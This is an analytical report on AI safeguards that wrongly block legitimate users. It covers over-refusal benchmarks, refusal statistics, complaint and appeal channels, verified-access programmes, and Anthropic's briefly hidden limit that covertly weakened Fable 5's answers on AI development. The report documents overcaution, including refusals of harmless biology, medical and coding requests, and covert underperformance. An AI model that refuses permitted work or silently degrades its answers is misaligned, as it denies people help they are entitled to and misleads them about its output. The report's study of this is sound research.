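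The published audits may be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of that standard. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help somebody sue for discrimination. The city's maximum fine for a continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a federal case could cost much more.

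A longer search found more audits but not many more employers. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city didn't keep the audits in one place. They concluded that the audits were inadequate tests for bias. Many lacked demographic data, and the missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8.

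Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The DCWP agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

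The Council does not appear to have amended Local Law 144 by late 2026. In August, the DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still described the original requirements. The Council did pass *Local Law No. 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and it has considered *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), which would create an AI oversight office within the DCWP. It also held a hearing on a package of AI bills in October. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected to several of them for the US Chamber of Commerce but described none as a change to Local Law 144.

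The city changed its enforcement more than its law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger DCWP budget and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over at the start of the year. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stronger enforcement may make more audits public, but it can't add a minimum impact ratio to the law or stop employers from arranging their hiring so that the law doesn't apply.

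Several of the explanations fit this case. The people the law fails go mostly unnoticed, because rejected applicants rarely know software played a part. Amending the definition of a covered tool would reopen a dispute that took two rounds of comments to settle. Wright and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Public alarm explains much less, because few people seem to have been alarmed after 2023.

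The law also persists because most employers can avoid it by deciding that it doesn't cover them, which leaves them little reason to campaign for its repeal. A stricter version would probably have helped more applicants but also drawn more opposition.

### A test: who pays for a wrongful block

A company may lose money when its safeguard blocks a paying customer, while a regulator whose rule does the same loses nothing directly. If this difference matters, companies should correct overly strict rules faster than governments do.

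The dates so far seem to fit the idea that rule-makers revise a rule faster when it loses them sales. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in two months, while Colorado and the EU each took about two years to revise their AI laws. But companies don't need a legislature's consent, so the difference could simply reflect McGarity's point about procedure. The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, without needing a vote and without having lost any sales of its own.

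A fairer test would compare rules within the same company. If lost sales drive corrections, the company should first fix the rules that block many customers and take longer over those that block a few specialists. Anthropic's August update fits this prediction, because it unblocked everyday biology questions but left professional research blocked. But the update also fits the company's own explanation that professional research is closer to weapons work. A case where a rule blocks specialists doing low-risk work would help tell the two explanations apart.

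Lost sales should also make companies quicker to loosen a strict rule than to tighten a weak one, unless the weak one loses them customers too. One such weakness led to the June export controls, which kept Fable 5 off the market, and Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier within weeks.

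## How tests and usage data reveal wrongful blocking

Outside researchers look for wrongful blocking by sending a model harmless requests and counting the refusals. The company that runs the model can also count how often its safeguards are triggered in real use. The two methods can give very different results for the same filter. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A month later, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model refused 99.4% of a set of questions about rare diseases.

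### How an over-refusal benchmark is built

An over-refusal benchmark is a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The first, XSTest, has 250 prompts that researchers wrote by hand, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" By 2024 XSTest had become too easy, because the best models answered nearly all of its prompts. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts.

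Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each one into five harmless prompts meant to provoke a refusal. A question about killing someone might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models checked the results, and a prompt generally stayed in if at least two judged it safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of a little over 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

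Some of these prompts are probably harmful after all. When Cui and colleagues compared the three checkers with human experts, the checkers passed 16% of harmful prompts, which suggests that just under 2% of the final collection of 80,000 could be harmful. That would be about 1,400 prompts, as many as the hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so these are more likely to end up in the hard subset, where some refusals may be correct.

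Testers also have to decide whether each answer is a refusal. Searching for stock refusal phrases is easy but unreliable, as Jordan (2026) found on 7,664 prompts in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a pair of AI judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search found a rate of only 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational way.

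How partial answers are counted can change the over-refusal rate even more. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) used 318 prompts from FalseReject, a 2025 benchmark, and sorted the answers into refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, answered 56% of the prompts fully and gave at least a safe partial answer to 95%, so its over-refusal rate is about 5% if partial answers count as help and 44% if they don't. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) scores the quality of each partial answer to a health question.

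To measure both kinds of error, Cui and colleagues also ran 600 harmful prompts on 32 models. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in exactly the same order.

This trade-off may be avoidable, despite the correlation. Aravindan and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more by adding a signal to its internal activity. Its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless prompts it fully answered also fell, from 56% to 38%. With a more carefully chosen signal, the model improved on the original in both respects, complying with 27.5% of harmful prompts and fully answering 61% of harmless ones. The same method made a second model safer, but that model still fully answered fewer harmless prompts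 than before.

### Results for current models

Jordan's August 2026 test covered six models. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused and, for Opus 5, the percentage that a separate classifier blocked. HarmBench consists of harmful prompts, so a high figure there is good.

| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Opus 5's classifier | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
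|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 13.0 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
| HarmBench | 59.7 | 34.6 | 98.4 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 82.2 |

XSTest barely separates these models any more, but the harder benchmarks still do. The results also depend on whether the classifier's blocks are counted along with the model's own refusals. Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset if only its own refusals count, but its rate is 23.6%, the third highest, when the classifier's blocks are included. Leaving out the classifier would also make Opus 5 look the least safe of the six on HarmBench, although the model and classifier together stop 94.3% of the harmful prompts. Researchers chose the harmless prompts because models tend to refuse them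 by mistake, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users get refused.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used protein-design tasks in *RefusalBench* to show that ranking models by refusal rate alone can be badly misleading. They wrote each task in three versions that differed only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or, in the riskiest version, a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. They compared how often a model refused the riskiest version and the harmless one.

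| Model | Refused, harmless version | Refused, riskiest version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most tasks overall but hardly distinguished between safe and risky work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as its predecessor, which had already refused all of the riskiest ones. The difference between refusal rates for risky and safe tasks is an imperfect measure because even the riskiest tasks described legitimate research, so refusing a genuine researcher counts as a success. Weidener and colleagues all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had encountered such refusals in practice.

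Researchers sometimes discover wrongful blocks by accident, when refusals spoil a test of something else. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests models on predicting how software, games and other environments would respond to an action. Fable 5 refused 80% of the 1,632 tasks and Opus 5 refused 64%. The newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused 41%, and the older Opus 4.8 refused none. Saban and colleagues attribute nearly all of these refusals to Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards.

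*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure option. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The order of the options can't make the question more dangerous, so the safeguard was probably reacting to the wording. The refusals came without a reason, and the researchers could not investigate further.

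Other tests find little or no wrongful blocking, even in biology. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on questions about laboratory protocols, with 1,490 attempts per model. Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. A model's refusal rate on one kind of biology question therefore does not reliably predict its rate on another.

### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

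Most over-refusal benchmarks use requests that are harmless by design. In *Blind Refusal* (April 2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar instead looked at requests to break rules that arguably don't deserve to be obeyed. They claim that models refuse such requests without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers and landlords. Some rules were legitimate and served as controls. In the other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One absurd rule was a workplace ban on wearing red that had no safety or branding reason.

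An AI judge removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule and requests that involved forgery. It also marked cases where a helpful answer would require knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the cases and passed 98%.

Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3. With the models' identities hidden, GPT-5.4 then classified each answer as help, an outright refusal or a deflection. A deflection offers sympathy, general information or legal alternatives but doesn't enable the user to do what they asked. The headline refusal rate includes deflections.

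The models failed to help in 75.4% of 19,430 answers about bad rules. They helped in 24.6%, compared with 4.2% for legitimate rules. The need for dangerous knowledge explains only part of this, since the models still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that required none. In 57.5% of the answers about bad rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but it often still declined to help.

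The models varied widely. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of them, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to get around legitimate rules. It was more permissive without being much better at telling bad rules from legitimate ones.

Critics could reply that "blind" is the wrong word. The models helped about six times as often with bad rules as with legitimate ones, and more than half of their refusals discussed what was wrong with the rule, so they seem to have noticed the injustice and declined anyway. But human reviewers thought the AI judge gave the models too much credit for such discussion.

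They could also object to counting deflections as refusals. A tenant who asks how to evade an unfair rule and learns how to challenge it has received some help, perhaps better than what they asked for. But the researchers wrote the requests so that such advice wouldn't answer them.

A more serious objection is that the models had only the user's account to go on. The researchers knew each rule was bad because they had designed the cases that way. In real use, some people who tell the same story will be lying or leaving something out, and a model has no way to check. The requested help could also be risky in itself, since the instructions for selecting cases expressly allowed trespass, lock-picking and signal jamming. The AI judge found that about 70% of the unhelpful answers cited some harm separate from breaking the rule, though Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high.

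The 59.6% figure is Pattison and colleagues' best response to the point about risky requests, but it isn't relevant to the one about unverifiable stories. Their study is good evidence that models usually decline to help people evade bad rules, and weaker evidence that most of those refusals are mistakes. They also worry that advice on getting around bad rules will become harder to find as people turn from public forums to chatbots. If so, over-refusal could help other bad rules survive, but they didn't test this.

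### What usage data add

Researchers choose the prompts in a benchmark, so they can't tell from it how many users are wrongly blocked. A company can measure this directly from its usage data, though an average can hide how much more often some users are blocked than others.

A low average block rate can hide heavy blocking in one field. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and the filter blocks 90% of them. Those blocks add 2.7 percentage points to the average. If blocks in other fields add another two points, the company can truthfully report a rate below 5%, although biologists can hardly use the product. Fable 5's launch average could stay low in the same way, even though most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model.

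Okonkwo and colleagues found large differences even within medicine and biology. They tested Fable 5 before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist clinical images | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exams | 12.4% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research papers | 20.0% |
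| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark, and none on RareBench. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that their RareBench prompt had contributed to Fable 5's refusals, because it described the model as a clinical decision support system. When they removed that description and resubmitted the refused questions, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

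How capable a model looks also depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers. Fable 5 answered 79.7% of all MedQA questions correctly, the lowest score of the four models, but 96.6% of the ones it didn't refuse, the highest. It didn't get the higher score mainly by refusing hard questions, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that it refused or got wrong.

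Counting by session has a similar problem. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a block, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one. In practice, blocks are concentrated among people in certain fields, so fewer users are blocked, but those users are blocked more often. The share of users who were blocked, broken down by field, would show this pattern much better than the share of sessions.

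A session rate can improve because a filter has driven people away. If two-thirds of the biologists in the invented example stop using the product, biology falls from 3% of sessions to about 1%, and its contribution to the average falls from 2.7 points to 0.9, even though the filter hasn't changed. Neither benchmarks nor block rates record the users who left or the questions people never asked because they expected a refusal.

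Tests and usage data also can't establish whether a blocked request was harmful. In a benchmark, researchers or AI judges decide this from the text alone. A company can read a sample of the requests it blocked, but it often doesn't know who sent them or why. Anthropic's figure of under 5% counts every session in which a safeguard fired, rightly or wrongly. Since attackers are rare, most of those sessions were probably harmless, but the figure doesn't show how many.

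### What Anthropic publishes about each kind of error

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 has much more detail on missed harm than on wrongful blocks. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also published results from an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get past the safeguards and could start again whenever they blocked it.

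The announcement gives only one figure on wrongful blocks, the session average. It includes no estimate of how many blocks were mistaken and no breakdown of the rate by field.

Later documents contain more information about wrongful blocks, including the drop in biology fallbacks in August and the comparison of false positives in Fable 5.1's system card. However, the August update gave no rate for missed harm.

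A company might hesitate to publish details that would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep successful jailbreaks secret, but a weaker reason to withhold how often the filter blocks requests in each field, because attackers can already see when it blocks them.

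## How affected users complain, appeal or get an exemption

A company can see from usage data that it blocked a request, but rarely whether the person had a good reason to send it. The person knows the reason, so a complaint could supply it. How much the company learns from complaints depends on what it tells people when it blocks their requests and what it does with their replies.

### Reporting a blocked request to Anthropic

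If a student asks Claude Opus 5.5 a virology question and the biology classifier flags it, Opus 5 normally answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The student sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. If the student has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

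When Claude refuses a request made through the API, the response gives the developer a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One of the categories is AI development, which Fable 5 restricted at launch without telling users. Some refusals fit no named category and come with no explanation. In Anthropic's example, the explanation is only that the request "could enable cyber harm", which doesn't help a developer find the words that caused the refusal if they were in a file or a search result.

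Some earlier notices were more accusing. In April 2026, a user asked the programming tool Claude Code about configuration options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code responded that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy" and linked to a form for requesting an exemption. The user quoted the notice in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026).

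A user who thinks a block was wrong can press "Send feedback". Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but on its help page it neither says who reads them nor promises a reply. The student's report might improve the classifier for later users, but it won't get Opus 5.5 to answer the original question.

Anthropic does have a formal appeals process, but Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* covers only banned accounts, organisations whose access the company has paused, and warnings sent in error. In November, the page also warned of slower replies than normal. The company publishes some results for bans:

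| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |

About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period. That could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that reviewers seldom change a decision. The totals aren't enough to tell which, but publishing them at least lets outsiders ask. Anthropic's transparency report, updated in January 2026, has no such figures for users' reports of wrongly blocked requests.

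### Reporting a blocked request to OpenAI

OpenAI may hold a request back for an extra automated check. In its coding tool Codex, the user sees a message that the check can take extra time and may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model. If the check finds that the answer can't be provided safely, the message changes to "This content can't be shown". Neither message names the subject that caused the problem, though some older versions mention cybersecurity or biology.

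When an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check everything it sends to certain models, whatever the subject, so a security researcher could have to wait for help with a holiday itinerary. Clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but doesn't immediately end these checks. If harmless work is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks users to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task. OpenAI wrote these instructions for GPT-5.6, and some details may have changed with its newer models.

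According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation using the API can temporarily lose access to the models OpenAI considers most capable at hacking if its suspicious traffic passes a certain threshold. If the business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person. A business can appeal to support to regain access before the seven-day suspension ends. Unlike a thumbs-down, a successful appeal restores access, but it helps little if the reply takes a week.

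### The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Some users complain in public instead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a stricter filter in April 2026. That month, developers filed more than 30 reports on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, about Claude Code wrongly citing policy violations. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an investigation by The Register, describes a steep rise in such reports since October 2025.

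Users reported that Claude had refused prompts written in Russian and flagged teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. Others had obtained an exemption for security work, but the filter didn't recognise it when they used the API.

Users also complained to the makers of other products. Cursor, a code editor, lets its users choose among several companies' models. One user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic's filter had blocked requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise in programming. The user named both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so it isn't certain which model was involved. Cursor's support staff replied to a similar complaint, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, that they were seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" and suggested switching to another model.

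These reports are good evidence that the filter made mistakes, because "Hello, world!" is harmless whatever the user's intentions. It is hard to estimate from them how often the filter did so, because we don't know what share of wrongly blocked users filed a report on GitHub. Thirty reports would mean 300 such users if one in ten filed a report, or 300,000 if one in 10,000 did. Most people probably rephrase the request or switch models, as Cursor's staff advised.

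The increase is also hard to interpret. It began months before Opus 4.7 came out, so the new filter can't explain all of it. Claude Code may have gained users over the same period, and people who see others complaining are more likely to complain themselves. The rate of reports per thousand blocked sessions would solve some of these problems, but only Anthropic has the data to calculate it.

Complaints on GitHub come from programmers. A nurse who gets a weaker answer about a drug interaction is unlikely to file a bug report there, so a company that relied on counts of GitHub complaints would hear mostly about blocked code.

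### Verified-access programmes

A company can loosen a filter for people it has vetted without changing it for everyone. In 2025, Anthropic's staff manually checked organisations' legitimacy and information security before exempting them from some classifiers. The company has since set up two formal programmes.

The Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with a short form and a single level of access. A user approved in September published the acceptance email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval unblocked basic penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), red teaming and bug bounty work, but not ransomware development or large-scale data theft. In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, which give access to its Mythos models as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models. The table is based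 on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations that test critical systems |
| Main work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
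| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and nearly all must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. For Red Team Access, organisations must also confirm that they carry out background checks and meet several security requirements. They must also provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

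Blocked users may have trouble finding out what the programme covers. In November, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5.5 still listed the model as unavailable through the programme, although the company had added it in October.

The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer, and Anthropic has published less about it. It gives organisations doing life sciences research Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the programme the following month but didn't include the number of participants or a waiting time. Anthropic had also opened a smaller route in July, when it offered possible exemptions to recipients of its rare-disease research grants.

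In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced its equivalent programme for security work. By November the programme had two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to specialist models. Approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and businesses can't extend it to their customers. OpenAI's developer documentation doesn't give a waiting time or an enrolment figure. The company has a separate trusted-access scheme for biologists at approved organisations.

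### The security case, and the people left out

Vetting gives a company information about users that a filter can't get from the text of a request. Suppose one in 100,000 people who send a certain request is malicious, and answering a malicious request does a million times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. The company should block the request, because the blocking threshold described earlier is then about one malicious sender in a million. Now suppose everyone applies for verification, and the company approves 90% of the harmless applicants and 1% of the malicious ones. Only about one in nine million approved users is malicious, so the company can answer the request from them.

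The numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows how many malicious applicants get through. An attacker could also steal an approved account, which is presumably why Anthropic has rules for passwords and access keys. But requiring an ID should deter some people who would misuse the model, and data retention makes it easier to catch others.

The main complaint is that some users can't get an exemption or won't apply for one. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they worked on. Claude found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the application process, which meant waiting several business days, handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, an openly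 downloadable model, confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

The engineer doesn't describe applying, so the story isn't evidence that Anthropic turns such people away. It does show that applying is a burden some people won't accept for a one-line fix. It also suggests that the block gave little protection in this case, since an attacker could have used GLM 5.3 too. Anthropic says nobody needs the programme to review code or patch known issues. If the engineer was doing only that, the block was a false positive, and Anthropic should have fixed the classifier instead of asking for a passport.

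Small firms and people working alone face stricter limits. A small testing company that lacks the usual industry credentials can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers, so a one-person consultancy without those credentials doesn't qualify. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include penetration testing. The September email listed basic penetration testing among the activities it unblocked, so a newcomer working alone may now be allowed to do less than an earlier applicant was, although with more capable models.

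For people outside the United States, the complaint was strongest in September, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to expand access abroad. In October Anthropic listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including the organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December rules don't limit Defense Access to Americans, but a firm can still be turned down because of the country it works in, however good its security is.

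Each of these limits may have a sound reason. A government that can force a company to hand over its access is a real risk, and two testers' certifications are easier to check than one person's word. Whether the limits exclude too many defenders depends on how many applicants fail and why, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports on its programme pages.

### Rewards for reporting harm but not wrongful blocks

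Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In 2025 it gave $25,000 to a researcher who had found a universal jailbreak, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The help index in Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a bug bounty for model safety but nothing similar for wrongful blocks. OpenAI's instructions for reporting a mistaken block don't mention payment either, though other companies may offer it.

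Anthropic charges customers for some biology requests that it wrongly blocks. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, and says it charges for blocked requests only in categories where it measures few false positives.

The rewards for reporting jailbreaks and wrongful blocks differ for practical reasons. Universal jailbreaks are rare and take skill to find, whereas anybody can produce hundreds of wrongful blocks, as the automated over-refusal benchmarks show. A company that paid for each wrongful block would get many near-identical reports. Attackers could also get paid through such a scheme while using it to press for looser filters.

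A company could avoid much of this by paying only for reports of patterns, such as a filter blocking prompts in Russian. Finding and documenting such a pattern takes work, and staff could check it without knowing who sent the original requests. At present, a company gets carefully tested evidence that its filter is too weak, but the evidence that it is too strict comes mostly from irritated users who have no reason to investigate further.

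### Whether exemptions reduce the pressure to fix the rule

Security firms and research institutes are among the users best able to show that a filter is too broad. Once they have an exemption, they have less reason to argue about the filter that still applies to everyone else.

Exemptions also make the general filter easier to defend by the company's own reasoning. In the invented example, vetting removes 90% of the harmless users from the general pool but almost none of the malicious ones, so the malicious share of the pool rises about tenfold, to roughly one in 10,000. Blocking requests from this pool then looks more justified, although the harmless users still in it have done nothing differently. Many of them may be too small, too new or too busy to get verified.

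Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter blocks on permitted work, and the September email directs them to a special form for reporting false positives. Anthropic promises that its team will review the specific block, which is more than it offers users who press "Send feedback". Users with exemptions therefore also have the better complaints channel, but they will use it mainly for work covered by their exemption.

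Anthropic has kept loosening the general filters while running these programmes, so exemptions clearly haven't ended the pressure to fix the rules. Its August update reduced biology fallbacks, and in September it estimated that Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity safeguards would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session. But professionals can now seek exemptions for most of the work that stayed blocked, such as drug development and penetration testing. Anthropic says this work stayed blocked because it carries the most risk. It could also have stayed blocked because Anthropic had less reason to refine a filter once its most persistent critics could get an exemption.

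## What companies admit when a safeguard harms legitimate users

Companies admit problems with their safeguards at different times. Some warn at launch that a filter will block harmless requests. Others apologise after complaints and change the rule, or withdraw a product and then explain the failure. One statement can do several of these things, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in October 2025 that restrictions meant to protect users in distress had made ChatGPT less useful to many others.

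### A warning in advance

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would affect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had kept the safeguards broad so that it could release the model early. It promised to narrow them as soon as possible but gave no date, though it said some biomedical researchers would get access without the biology filter "in the coming weeks".

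The warning was useful because a biologist who read it could decide on the first day not to rely on Fable 5. It also required little of Anthropic, which had already decided to launch and could now answer any complaint by pointing out that it had told people what to expect. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

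A warning of this kind is worth more if the company then keeps its promise. Some of the worst blocks disappeared quickly. The question "What is protein?" got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article about the filters that week, and in August Anthropic narrowed the whole biology filter. But in September Anthropic gave much the same warning about Fable 5.1, whose classifiers would still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. If a company repeats the warning with every model, its users may never get the precise filter it keeps promising.

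### An apology and a reversal

A fourth restriction, the hidden limit on AI development, appeared on page 13 of the system card but not in the launch announcement. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. The passage, which Willison (2026) copied to his blog the next day, lists three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, adding signals to the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the restriction, but users couldn't tell when it applied.

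Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Fable 5 would have weakened roughly 30% of its answers to them. They may send much more than average, which would make the share lower.

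Researchers objected most strongly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He said he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Academics also worried that they couldn't benchmark the model reliably if its abilities might be secretly limited.

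Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. He thought the restriction would therefore widen the leading company's lead instead of slowing it down.

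Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help too. That claim is harder to support from the system card, which describes a restriction on training infrastructure and chip design, not medical applications. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not check whether the filter had gone beyond its stated scope.

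A hidden filter can make people doubt many more answers than it changes. Suppose Fable 5 gives poor answers to 2% of requests for ordinary reasons, and the filter spoils another 0.03%. The filter would then cause only about one in 70 poor answers, but users couldn't tell which one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) similarly argued that a visible filter would do less damage even if it triggered ten times as often, because at worst people would get an answer from Opus 4.8 and know it.

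Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, a day after the launch. From that week, Fable 5 would handle flagged requests as visibly as those on biology and cybersecurity. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company also explained why it had hidden the restriction. People can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until the notices stop, so the filter has to withstand such testing, which takes time to get right. A hidden filter gives attackers less feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, block very little harmless work and launch sooner.

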